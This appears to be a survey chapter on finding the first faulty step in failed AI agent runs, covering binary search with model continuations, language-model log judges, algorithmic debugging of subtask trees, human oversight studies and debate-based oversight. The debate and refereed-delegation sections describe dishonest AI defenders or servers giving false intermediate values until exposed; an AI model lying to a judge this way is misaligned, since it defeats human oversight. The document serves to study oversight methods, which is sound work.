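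Henderson and colleagues verify a sample of Google's results in a similar way, by rerunning the test at least eight times on both the suspected version and the one before it. They repeat this 17 hours later, in case the failure depended on the time of day or something else outside the code.

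## How well has halving worked on the outputs of language models?

Halving has worked best when a program answers the queries by restarting a model and checking its final answers. When a recent language model answers them by reading the log instead, halving is about as accurate as reading the whole log once but uses about three times as many tokens. No controlled study appears to have tested the method with human reviewers.

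### Restarting a model from the midpoint

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, a method that labels the steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong to train process reward models. Earlier projects either paid people to label each step or restarted a model from every step to see whether it could still reach the right answer.

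OmegaPRM runs a binary search on a wrong solution. To test a state, it has a model finish the solution from there eight times, and the state passes if any continuation reaches the right answer. Liang and colleagues later also used continuations in a binary search of agents' runs.

In the paper's worked example, the search first tests the state after step 4, from which a quarter of the continuations succeed. It then tests the states after step 6, from which half succeed, and step 7, from which none do, so it identifies step 7 as the first error. A search through eight steps requires these three tests. The rise from a quarter to a half doesn't affect the result, because a state passes if even one continuation succeeds.

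OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations it generates, so it can search the many that end in wrong answers. It favours those that began from a state where the model usually succeeds, since they contain mistakes the model could have avoided. Luo and colleagues ran up to 100 searches per question on training questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. With the same computing budget, restarting from every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million. Luo and colleagues used 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels for training.

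Halving explains only a small part of this 75-fold gain. OmegaPRM is designed to cut each solution into 16 pieces, so a search takes about four tests instead of the 16 needed to restart from every piece. Most of the remaining gain presumably comes from reusing the continuations.

Luo and colleagues judged the labels by how well a reward model trained on them performed. When Gemini Pro answered each of 500 test problems 64 times, a majority vote was right on 67.2% of them. Weighting the votes with the OmegaPRM reward model raised this to 69.4%, compared with 67.6% for a reward model trained on PRM800K, a large set of steps labelled by people. The labels were therefore useful for training, but the researchers did not compare the located steps with human judgements, so these figures don't measure how often the search found the right step.

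### Lucky recoveries and hard prefixes

A continuation can give the wrong result for a *prefix*, the part of the solution before the restart, in two ways. If the prefix contains an error that the model then corrects, the prefix passes the test and the search moves past the error. If the prefix is correct but the rest of the problem is hard, every continuation may fail, and the search then identifies a correct step as the error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes both mistakes to the test depending on what the model does next rather than on whether the steps so far are right.

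Running more continuations makes the search less likely to reject a sound state but more likely to accept one that contains an error. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from some state. At least one of eight continuations then succeeds 57% of the time. If the state is sound but hard, the search wrongly rejects it 43% of the time. If the state contains an error that the model repairs one time in ten, the search wrongly accepts it 57% of the time. With 32 continuations, the rate of wrong rejection falls to 3% and the rate of wrong acceptance rises to 97%.

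*SCAN* (2025) attributes most mislabelled steps to the limitations of the model that writes the continuations. A stronger model would fail less often when continuing from a correct prefix, but it would probably also repair more errors in an incorrect one.

Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out questions that were too hard or too easy for the model. They also found that the yes-or-no rule discards useful information in the success rate. In a small test, a reward model trained on success rates classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on yes-or-no labels.

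### Comparing each state with the start

Sun and colleagues also use halving to label solutions in their March 2025 paper, but they changed the rule for judging a state. They divide the model's success rate from that state by its success rate from the bare question, and call the state bad if the result is 0.5 or less. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time from the bare question but only 20% of the time from state 5, the ratio is one-third and state 5 is bad, though OmegaPRM would probably have passed it. The published measure also accounts for how probable each continuation's text was, and averages the results of two models.

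To choose the threshold, Sun and colleagues looked at 1,000 human-labelled steps. Some steps marked wrong still led to successful continuations, so lucky recoveries do occur in practice. The experts settled on 0.5 after spot checks, but the researchers didn't test how other thresholds would affect data quality because of the cost.

The researchers made two further changes to save computation. Models tend to go wrong earlier on harder problems, so the search begins a quarter of the way through the solution on hard problems and three quarters of the way through on easy ones. It also runs fewer continuations on problems that the model often solves. They compared three searches on the same 800 wrong solutions.

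| Search | States tested | Continuations | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order from the first step | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Plain halving | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive halving | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Going in order took 5.3 tests per solution and plain halving took 3.3. These figures are close to the theoretical 5.5 and 3.3 for solutions of ten steps, the average length here. The savings are modest because the solutions are short. Moving the starting point saved only 81 tests out of 2,620, so nearly all the benefit of the adaptive version came from running fewer continuations.

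Sun and colleagues also tested their reward model on ProcessBench, where human experts have marked the errors in mathematical solutions. It scored 35.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. The same base model scored 41.1 after training on human labels from PRM800K and 26.6 after training on labels made by restarting from every step. PRM800K is 16 times as large as the new dataset, so the comparison with human labels reflects dataset size as well as label quality.

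*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) applied halving on a much larger scale, to about 553,000 wrong solutions to problems that include images, and kept the rule that one success is enough. In all these searches, as in those of Liang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, a program compares the final result with a known answer or runs tests, so the method needs tasks that can be checked this way.

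### A model that reads the log

Zhang and colleagues tested halving without restarting any of the runs. For each of their 184 failure logs, they asked GPT-4o to find the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Automatically generated teams of agents produced 126 of the logs, and one hand-built team produced the other 58.

The model searched each log in three ways: all at once, step by step and by halving. Zhang and colleagues ran each method with and without the correct answer to the original task. The table shows how often the model named the right step with each method.

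| Method | Generated teams, answer given | Generated teams, no answer | Hand-built team, answer given | Hand-built team, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

On the logs from generated teams, which have at most ten steps, halving beat a random guess when the model was given the correct answer. Without the answer, all three methods did worse than chance. On the 58 logs from the hand-built team, halving found the right step in four, and the other methods found it in two to five. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

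Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer. When the hand-built team's logs were divided into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps up to 93–130 steps, all three methods scored close to 0% in the longest group. Halving a log of that length takes about seven queries about which half contains the error, and one wrong answer makes the search miss it.

Halving wasn't the best method for getting close to the error either. On the hand-built team's logs, it came within five steps 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the step-by-step method and 43% for the all-at-once method.

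The comparison put halving at a disadvantage because its prompt told the model to output only "upper half" or "lower half", while the other two prompts asked for reasons. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request for reasons from the step-by-step prompt, its accuracy on the generated teams' logs fell by 4.4 percentage points, more than the gap between step by step and halving in the table.

To answer a half query, the model had to guess where in a stretch of text the worst mistake was, without examining the files or data at the midpoint. As the search narrowed, the model could also no longer see the earlier steps. In the last round, it might compare two steps that both used a figure from step 3 without being able to see step 3.

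As the reading argument predicts, halving used about twice as many tokens as one full reading. (The paper's pseudocode differs from its prompt and gives the model only the first half of each stretch. That would have cost about the same as one full reading, so the token count suggests that the experiment followed the prompt.)

### Stronger models and longer logs

The 2026 paper on SearchAuditor repeated the comparison with newer models and a much larger set of failures. Its benchmark contains 1,243 failed runs of agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The runs average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. All the models reasoned at high effort before answering, which removes the main handicap of the earlier halving prompt. They could not browse the web or see the correct answer. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step that the annotators marked.

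| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 38.3% | 28.8% | 32.1% |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 22.7% | 23.1% |
| Halving | 39.0% | 29.1% | 32.8% |
| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 36.1% | 39.9% |

Halving beat a single full reading by less than one percentage point with every model, or four to nine runs out of 1,243. It did worse than a single reading on a test that required the model to come close to the right step and also name the kind of error. With GPT-5.5, halving passed this test 29.4% of the time, compared with 32.9% for a single reading, perhaps because the few messages left after halving no longer show how the run failed. Halving also used about three times as many input tokens as a single reading (with GPT-5.5, 203,000 compared with 69,000).

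Models have still become much better at half queries. A success rate of 39% over about five rounds corresponds to answering each query correctly about 83% of the time. GPT-4o's 6.9% in the earlier experiment corresponds to about 64% per query for a log of 50 steps, which takes about six rounds. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different tasks and labels.

Going step by step was the least accurate method with all three models. It stops at the first step that looks wrong, so a single false alarm ends the search. Gemini stopped after an average of 8.5 calls, although the runs average about 36 steps and the median error comes 58% of the way through.

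*SearchAuditor* gains its advantage by reading the log three times. The first reading has no set procedure, the second works backwards from requirements that the final answer fails to support, and the third works forwards from a plan of what the question requires. The model then rereads the messages around each proposed step and chooses between them. On a sample of 300 runs, replacing the second and third readings with repeats of the first lowered accuracy from 49% to 46%, and choosing by a fixed voting rule instead lowered it to 44%.

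The researchers also tested whether knowing the error's location helps an agent recover, and found that it helped only when combined with specific advice on what to change. They restarted 213 failed runs of Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, from the step SearchAuditor had identified. With SearchAuditor's advice, 17.4% of the runs succeeded. With only a general instruction to reconsider, 5.6% did, which was worse than the 9.4% achieved by starting again from the beginning.

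### Searching without halving

The longest logs are too long to read comfortably in one pass. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 failed runs with a median size of 286,000 tokens, counting configuration files and system logs as well as the agent's steps. Their judge is a language model that opens files with tools. After its first answer, they prompt it three more times to challenge its conclusion and look for evidence it hasn't read, a method they call Continual Search. In a control condition, they prompt the judge only to reconsider.

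The score on these 50 runs measures whether the judge identified the right type of failure and the component responsible, not whether it found the step. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the score rose from 0.471 to 0.608, compared with 0.479 in the control. With GPT-5.5, it rose from 0.356 to 0.569 in both conditions, so asking the model to reconsider was enough to produce the gain. On TELBench, a set of 33 research runs where the task is to find the harmful passages, Opus improved from 9% to 15% and GPT-5.5 from 18% to 24%, a gain of two runs each.

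Opus improved as it read more. It had looked at 70.5% of the types of evidence after its first answer and 98.5% after the fourth, compared with 75.6% in the control. In one run, the judge first blamed an agent for not waiting long enough for a reply to an email. It later opened a configuration file and a console log, and found that the agent had waited the full three minutes and the simulated environment had delivered nothing. A reviewer who searched only the agent's steps could easily have blamed the agent, because the evidence was outside the trajectory.

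More searching didn't help when the judge had already seen nearly everything. On the short logs from the generated teams in Zhang and colleagues' collection, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437 after the extra prompts. Repeating the whole analysis independently didn't help on the longer logs in TRAIL, another collection of agent runs. A vote among four separate readings by Opus scored 0.430 there, below the 0.482 of a single reading and the 0.543 of Continual Search. Raj and colleagues report an average cost per run of $6.52 for the vote and $3.43 for Continual Search.

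Other recent systems follow the connections between steps. *FALAT* (2026) searches candidate steps and their dependencies, and reports better results than direct prompting on Zhang and colleagues' logs. *DeFA* (2026) builds a graph of how an error spread. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the resulting count. DeFA and the human annotators both identified step 16 as the source of the error. Following such links can skip unrelated steps between the cause and the symptom, whereas halving has to treat those steps as possible causes.

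*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) has two models judge every round of a web search in order, and a third settles disagreements. It uses the results to find material related to wrong answers and doesn't claim to identify the first error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) says most existing methods either prompt a strong model or train one on labelled failures, and proposes learning from failures without step labels.

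None of these newer systems for reading logs relies on halving, and the SearchAuditor paper includes it only for comparison. The newer systems that do halve a trajectory run continuations of it. *VERSE* (2026) supports using execution in general, not just with halving. It studied about 300 software tasks and found that reading a log identifies the kind of failure much more reliably than the step where it occurred. It concluded that finding the step requires execution.

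### How long it takes people to find the error

Labeling these benchmarks took a lot of human work. Three experts divided Zhang and colleagues' 184 logs equally, named the agent and step responsible in each, and marked any label they doubted. This took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, and each doubted between 15% and 30% of their labels.

The experts then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, instead of taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed and corrected any inconsistencies. This produced one agreed answer per log, though some logs may not have had one clear error. The instructions allowed for "some subjectivity" and told the experts to choose an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. The experts also didn't rerun the agents to test whether correcting the chosen step would have made the run succeed.

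For SearchAuditor's benchmark, the researchers considered it too slow to have people read every run from start to finish without help. Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed a few regions where the error might be, and one of four annotators checked the proposals and made the final decision. The annotators could reject the proposals, but seeing them first may have influenced where they looked. Only one person labelled each run, so the data can't show how often two people would choose the same step.

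The annotators began with 1,674 failed runs and discarded 431. Some had no real error or an incomplete log, and others had several independent errors of similar importance. Removing the runs with several errors makes the benchmark easier for every method that returns a single step, including halving, so scores on it may be higher than these methods would get on failures in general.

### Would halving help people?

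No published controlled study seems to have had people locate errors in AI trajectories by halving. Older work on programmers answering an automatic debugger's questions concerns ordinary programs. The closest studies of people and AI agents test whether people notice that a result is wrong.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants used the agent to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices. The pizza order went wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list in five of ten and the price comparison in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. A state check, in this case looking at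 the cart, would have revealed the error.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This suggests that a reasonable-looking process can distract people from a wrong answer, though the study didn't test state checks.

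In the third study, an improved interface helped participants find errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. It had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, though Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the improved interface that the agent was right. A trial of halving should therefore measure accuracy and confidence as well as time.

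*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar overconfidence among 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that caused no obvious failure. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A reviewer who made the same mistake in a binary search would call a bad state good and search the wrong half. But the participants didn't know whether the code had a defect, whereas a reviewer starting a binary search knows that the end state is bad and often has a symptom to look for.

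The experiments with language models support only limited conclusions about people. People would also need time for the extra reading that half queries require. The accuracy figures don't apply to people, because a person can remember the discarded half, open the files and run a test, while the models in these comparisons had only the text of the log. The continuation experiments show that halving saves work when a program judges the states, but not whether a person could judge them quickly or correctly.

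Such a study could base its target on the annotators' times, which averaged about 27 minutes per log, including identifying the responsible agent and writing an explanation. A ten-step log needs at most four state checks, so if reading one takes 27 minutes, halving would save time only if each check took less than about seven minutes.

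## How does the search work on a task made of subtasks?

Agents often delegate parts of a task to sub-agents, which may delegate in turn. The trajectory is then a tree of subtasks, and a reviewer can search it by judging the results of subtasks. Ehud Shapiro proposed this method, called *algorithmic debugging*, in 1982 for programs whose procedures call other procedures.

Caballero, Riesco and Silva describe the general scheme in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (2017). After a run produces a wrong result, the debugger repeats the run and records every call with its inputs and result. The calls form a tree, with each call below the one that made it. The debugger then shows a person one call at a time, and the person judges whether the result is right for those inputs. A call is faulty if its result is wrong but every call directly below it returned a right result.

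If the final result is wrong, the tree must contain a faulty call. To find one, the reviewer starts at the top call, moves to any call directly below it with a wrong result, and repeats. The tree is finite, so the search ends at a faulty call, which has a wrong result but no wrong results directly below it.

This argument holds without persistence. Two errors can cancel out, so a call with a right result may still have faulty calls below it. The search misses those errors when it discards that branch, but the result at the top is still wrong, so there must be a faulty call elsewhere. As when looking for a crossing, the search always finds a fault but may miss others.

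### A search through eleven subtasks

Suppose the retailer's agent had divided its revenue report among sub-agents. The number after each subtask counts the subtask itself and everything below it.

- Write the report (11)
  - Prepare the orders (4)
    - Remove unwanted orders (1)
    - Convert amounts to euros (1)
    - Subtract refunds (1)
  - Calculate revenue by region (5)
    - Prepare the customer table (2)
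      - Standardize region names (1)
    - Join orders to customers (1)
    - Sum by region (1)
  - Draw the chart (1)

Shapiro's *divide-and-query* looks for the subtask whose branch holds about half of the remaining suspects. If the reviewer answers "wrong", only that branch stays under suspicion. If the answer is "right", the whole branch drops out. (In a debate between AI systems, an opponent chooses the branch instead.)

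At first, any of the eleven subtasks could be at fault. The analyst starts with "Calculate revenue by region" because its branch contains five of them, the closest to half. Its sub-agent received orders worth €400,000 and returned a table that adds up to €460,000, so the result is wrong and the fault is among those five. "Prepare the customer table" covers two of them. The analyst finds that table correct, which leaves three. The analyst then checks the join, which turned 8,000 orders into 9,200 rows. That result is wrong and the join has no subtasks, so the join is at fault.

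The search took three questions. If the join and the sum had both been right, it would have taken four, and the fault would have been in "Calculate revenue by region" itself.

The analyst judges each result against its inputs, as in a step check, but here one answer can clear or condemn a whole branch.

*A Survey on Algorithmic Debugging Strategies* (Silva, 2011) compares several search orders on a small program that squares a number in three ways and tests whether the answers agree. One of the three ways contains a bug. The run consists of 27 calls. Asking about them from the bottom up takes 19 questions, working down from the top takes 12, and divide-and-query takes six.

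### Deep trees and flat trees

The number of questions depends heavily on the shape of the tree. If 100 subtasks form a chain, each delegating to the next, some branch always holds about half of the suspects, and seven questions are enough. If one task has 99 direct subtasks that delegate nothing, the reviewer may need 99 questions, as with the "octopus" version history of Courtiel and colleagues.

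Most trees lie in between. If no task has more than b direct subtasks, the reviewer can always find a question that eliminates roughly one in b + 1 of the suspects, whatever the answer. Searching 1,000 subtasks then takes at most about 17 questions when b is 2 and about 72 when b is 10. Silva gives a worst case on the order of b log₂ n, but uses b for the average number of direct subtasks.

Caballero and colleagues describe a way to fix flat trees by inserting artificial tasks that each combine several neighbouring ones. If fifty sub-agents each calculate one region's revenue, the reviewer can ask whether the combined revenue of the first 25 is right. This helps if the ledger has a combined figure for those regions, but it saves no work if the reviewer has to inspect all 25 results to answer.

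### Refining the choice of question

Shapiro's rule picks the largest branch that holds no more than half of the suspects. Hirunkitti and Hogger noticed in 1993 that a slightly larger branch may be closer to half. With nine suspects left in Silva's example, Shapiro's rule picks a branch of three, and theirs picks a branch of five. Both rules still need six questions in total.

Programmers considered this version optimal until Insa and Silva (2011) found counterexamples in *Optimal Divide and Query*. For a chain of three calls where nobody yet knows whether the final result is wrong, Hirunkitti and Hogger's rule allows starting with either the bottom call, whose branch contains one call, or the middle call, whose branch contains two, because both are equally close to half of three. Starting in the middle always takes two questions, while starting at the bottom takes an average of 2.25 if the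 three possible faults and the absence of any fault are equally likely.

The older rule goes wrong because it counts the call being asked about as part of its own branch, even though that call needs no further question once the person has answered. Insa and Silva balance the suspects below the call against those elsewhere in the tree, and prove that this gives the most even split at each question. Their version also accepts unequal weights, so a complicated call can count for more than a simple one. When the final result is known to be wrong and all calls have equal weight, as in most reviews, the older rule already splits the tree as evenly as possible.

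Silva measured the strategies on 29 Java programs, ranging from student exercises to a parser and a library. He placed the fault at every call in turn and simulated the answers, which meant 1,216 searches for one program. Shapiro's rule needed about 1% more questions than Hirunkitti and Hogger's, and working down from the top needed almost 7% more. Insa and Silva's version later did better than all of them. But these experiments counted only the number of questions, and the better strategies differ so little that a few hard questions could easily outweigh the differences.

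### Why a subtask can be easier to judge than a state

Silva's survey includes an example of a faulty sorting program. One of the debugger's questions is whether inserting 1 into the sorted list [3] should give [3, 1]. Anyone who knows what sorting means can answer "no" without seeing the program or the rest of the run.

A state picked at an arbitrary time is seldom this simple to judge, because it may contain half-finished work. A reviewer can judge a completed subtask by its purpose and partly by its inputs. The retailer's analyst no longer needs the ledger to reject the revenue table, because the orders used to make the table add up to a different total.

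The search works only if each subtask's inputs and result contain everything needed to judge it. Caballero and colleagues give the example of a call that retrieves everyone over 42 from a database. To judge it, a person needs to see the database as it was before the call and confirm that the call didn't change it. They know of only one algorithmic debugger, for the language Erlang, that handles programs whose parts run at the same time.

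*Practical Declarative Debugging of Mercury Programs* (MacLarty, 2005) describes a partial solution for Mercury, a programming language designed for large, reliable systems. The debugger lists every input and output operation that a call performed. In one example, a procedure writes three names as a table on a web page but fails to convert special characters in one of them. The debugger lists eleven write operations in its first question, nine in its second and six in its third, and then identifies the faulty procedure. Mercury also has no global variables that a call could change unnoticed. In 2005 the debugger still couldn't handle code that altered arrays in place.

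Some debuggers accept the answer "inadmissible" as well as "right" and "wrong". It means that the call should never have received its inputs. MacLarty describes a procedure that merges two sorted lists but has received [3, 2, 1] and [4, 5, 6]. It returns [3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6]. Nobody decided what it should do with an unsorted list, so this result is neither right nor wrong. Answering "wrong" would send the search into the merging procedure, although the mistake happened before it started. If the answer is "inadmissible", the search continues among the calls that could have produced the inputs.

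### How people cope with the questions

MacLarty concludes from experience that making questions easier matters more than reducing their number. He compares one question that takes two hours with 120 questions that take a minute each. The total time is the same, but a person interrupted during the two-hour question can lose much of what they had worked out.

One of MacLarty's cases was a bug in the Mercury compiler, a program of more than 300,000 lines. The debugger's first question filled over 1,800 lines. He could answer it only because he knew the procedure should have left its input unchanged. He saved the versions before and after and had another program compare them. He then marked the part that was wrong, and the debugger jumped to the call that had produced it. The question about that call took 13 lines, and the next answer located the bug, three questions after the start.

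MacLarty repeated the search with divide-and-query and needed seven questions, all but the last over a hundred lines long. One was about a helper procedure without useful comments, and he thought it would be almost impossible for someone unfamiliar with the code to answer. He could answer because he already knew where the bug was.

The order of the questions matters too. Divide-and-query jumps between unrelated parts of a program, so the person has to understand a new context each time. Working down from the top keeps successive questions related. On two bugs in the debugger itself, divide-and-query took 11 and 8 questions, while working from the top took 12 and 5. For the first bug, the questions were also shorter on average when working from the top. MacLarty still recommends divide-and-query for large searches, especially when the person knows the program well.

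In another case, the person could skip difficult questions and did so five times. They answered "wrong" five times, "right" twelve times and "inadmissible" three times. The search took about an hour and found only part of the bug, which extended over several procedures, but that part led the person to the rest. Mercury's debugger returns to skipped questions only when no others remain.

These cases show that the method can work on real bugs, but they are few, and most come from the debugger's own developer. Spafford and Viravan (1993), in *Pilot Studies on Debugging Oracle Assistants*, studied whether information about a program helps people judge which parts of it are correct. They observed 14 expert programmers looking for real faults in a program with about 4,300 executable lines of C, but didn't test divide-and-query.

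In the first study, four of eight programmers could consult the program's maintainer, who would answer any question except what the fault was, where it was or how to fix it. The programmers with access to him were not significantly faster or more accurate than those without. Two of the four asked two or three questions each, and the others asked 11 and 19. They mostly formed their own theory first and then wanted him to confirm it. One programmer without access, who suspected the wrong place, regarded asking for confirmation as something novices do.

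Across the studies, information alone didn't improve programmers' performance. They made more accurate decisions when the assistant watched them work and offered hints or questions unprompted. This evidence is weak because the first study had two programmers per condition, but it favours a method that chooses the questions over one that waits for the reviewer to request help.

### Why the method did not spread

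MacLarty gives three reasons why few programmers used algorithmic debugging. Most debuggers supported only part of a programming language, couldn't cope with long runs, and did too little to make the questions easier. In their slides *Divide-and-query and subterm dependency tracking in the Mercury declarative debugger*, MacLarty, Somogyi and Brown add that the method works well only for purely declarative programs, in which calls have no hidden side effects. In *Controlling search space materialization in a practical declarative debugger*, MacLarty and Somogyi write that even programmers who used purely declarative languages hadn't adopted it. They explain that a complete record of a program that runs for a second or two takes up gigabytes, so their debugger stores part of the tree and reruns the program to recover the rest.

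By 2017 Caballero and colleagues considered the storage problem solved, but algorithmic debugging had not become mainstream. Most of the tools were academic prototypes with limited language support and few options for the user. Caballero and colleagues write that almost no working programmer had heard of the method, 35 years after Shapiro proposed it.

### What carries over to sub-agents

Storage should be a minor problem for agents, because a run has hundreds or thousands of recorded steps rather than billions. The messages between an agent and its sub-agents also contain the instructions and the reported result, which make up much of each question.

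Side effects are a problem here too. If two sub-agents edit the same file, its final contents don't come from either subtask alone. A developer can give each sub-agent its own copy of the files and record its changes, as Mercury's debugger records output. The parent then combines the copies, and the reviewer can judge that step separately.

Unclear instructions are probably a bigger problem for agents than for programs, because agents delegate in ordinary language. Suppose the agent that calculated revenue by region had told its sub-agent only to match orders and customers by customer number. The 9,200-row table would then match the instruction. The analyst would judge both the join and the sum correct, so the search would place the error in the parent agent, which had failed to ask for current addresses. This works only if the reviewer sees the instruction the sub-agent received. A reviewer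 who judges the join against the retailer's original request will blame the sub-agent for following its instructions.

Searching the tree can also locate an omission. If an agent neither does a necessary check nor delegates it, its result is wrong, but the results of all its subtasks may be right. In that case, the search ends at that agent, even though no single step in its run was faulty.

As in the Mercury compiler case, a reviewer who notices one wrong figure in a long report should be able to mark it and go straight to the sub-agent that supplied it. This requires a record of where each figure came from.

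The search ends at a subtask, which may have taken a sub-agent eighty steps. If the subtask's inputs were sound but its result is wrong, the reviewer has a good starting state and a bad end state, and can continue the search by checking states within the sub-agent's run.

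## How does debate narrow a dispute to one step?

In all the searches so far, the reviewer has to judge intermediate work. In a debate, AI systems do most of the searching. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems to argue for competing answers to a question. The systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

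*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of a person asking where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply left that it expects to change the judge's mind. The possible points and replies form a tree, and instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, the two sides follow a single path through the tree to a claim that a person can judge. This narrowing is the *zoom-in*. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, describes one debater as holding a tree of claims while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent still ends at a sound leaf, the whole tree is probably sound.

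The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In their one small experiment, which used images of handwritten digits, a classifier that saw only six pixels of an image was right 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two agents competed to convince it. They stress that whatever the debaters reveal has to be genuine, and a debate about a coin flip is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

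### Two servers and a referee

The narrowing is easiest to follow when the two sides disagree about a calculation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum studied this case in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer asks several servers to run the same program. If their answers differ, the client acts as referee and finds out which are wrong without running the whole program. The client is sure to get the right answer if at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote is reliable only if most of them are.

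Suppose the program starts with 7 and multiplies it by 3 sixteen times, keeping only the last two digits each time. Server A reports 47 and server B reports 77. The client asks both for their value at the midpoint, and keeps halving the range of steps over which they go from agreeing to disagreeing.

| State | Server A | Server B | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 | 27 | 9 to 16 |
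| 12 | 87 | 17 | 9 to 12 |
| 10 | 43 | 43 | 11 and 12 |
| 11 | 29 | 39 | 11 |

Both servers report 43 for state 10. The client multiplies 43 by 3, gets 129 and keeps the last two digits, 29, so server B is wrong. The client does one multiplication instead of sixteen. For a program of a billion steps, about 30 comparisons would locate the disputed step.

The client never had to know whether 27 was the right value for state 8. It only had to check whether the two servers' claims about that state matched, whereas a reviewer working alone has to judge each state against some standard. Because the servers agree at the start and differ at the end, the search always ends at a step where they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it, just as a search by state checks always ends at a crossing. An honest server's values are all correct, so the state they agree on is correct,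 and recomputing the step from it proves the honest server right.

Giving false intermediate values doesn't help server B either. If it copies A and gives 87 for state 12, the search moves to steps 13 to 16, and B has to give states that lead from 87 to 77 in four steps. Multiplying correctly from 87 gives 47, so at least one of B's steps must be wrong.

Real program states can take up gigabytes, so the servers send *hashes*, short fingerprints of the whole state. Finding two different states with the same hash is practically impossible. Once the search reaches the disputed step, one server reveals the few pieces of memory that the step reads or changes, along with a short proof that they belong to the state whose hash both sides accepted (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022, *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*). The referee carries out that step and compares the resulting hash with the server's claim.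 *Dave* (2024), a related algorithm, treats the states as opaque. The referee needs only hashes that identify them and a way to verify a single step.

### What the referee takes for granted

The protocol requires at least one honest server. If both servers make the same mistake, their answers match and the referee doesn't investigate. If they make different mistakes, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong answer. Two copies of one language model could easily share a misunderstanding, which would leave no dispute to narrow.

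*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes a researcher who wants to know which of two models better predicts protein interactions, when testing a single prediction takes an expensive experiment. Two competing parties report the experimental values. If they disagree on any, the researcher tests one disputed value and then relies on whichever party got it right. The formal guarantee assumes one honest party, but Canetti and colleagues say that such protocols often seem to work when both parties merely want to win. One drawback is that a party that makes an honest mistake on the tested value loses its credibility on all the others.

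Both parties must also be describing the same well-defined computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to neural network training. The referee finds the first training step on which two servers differ, then the first differing operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. But computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Because different hardware adds numbers in different orders, two honest servers could disagree. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote versions of the common operations that fix the order, which added about 60% overhead to training or running a small Llama model.

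They also dropped the binary search because, with fewer than 100 checkpoints to compare at a time, it is quicker for the servers to send all the hashes at once. Comparing two hashes takes almost no effort, so comparing fewer of them would save little.

AI agents are much further from sharing a computation. Two agents could both produce a correct revenue report for the retailer even if one converted the currencies first and the other dropped the cancelled orders first. Their files would differ after almost every step, although neither had made a mistake. A referee could still compare their answers to a question that means the same thing to both, such as what the 2025 orders were worth in total after refunds.

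### Letting the opponent choose the half

In a debate, only one side needs to present a calculation. Irving and colleagues describe a defender that gives the result of a long simulation and the simulation's state at the halfway point. A challenger says which half contains a lie, and the defender then gives the state at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this until they disagree about a single step. The challenger does the heavy reading needed to choose a half each time, so the judge doesn't have to.

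*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on their research at OpenAI, gives an example with prime numbers. A dishonest defender claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It has to split its count, say into five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The challenger attacks the first half, because there are only four primes up to 10. The defender splits again, into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The challenger attacks the second of these. The judge, who has checked that each split adds up, now has to examine only the five numbers from 6 to 10. Only 7 is prime, so the defender loses.

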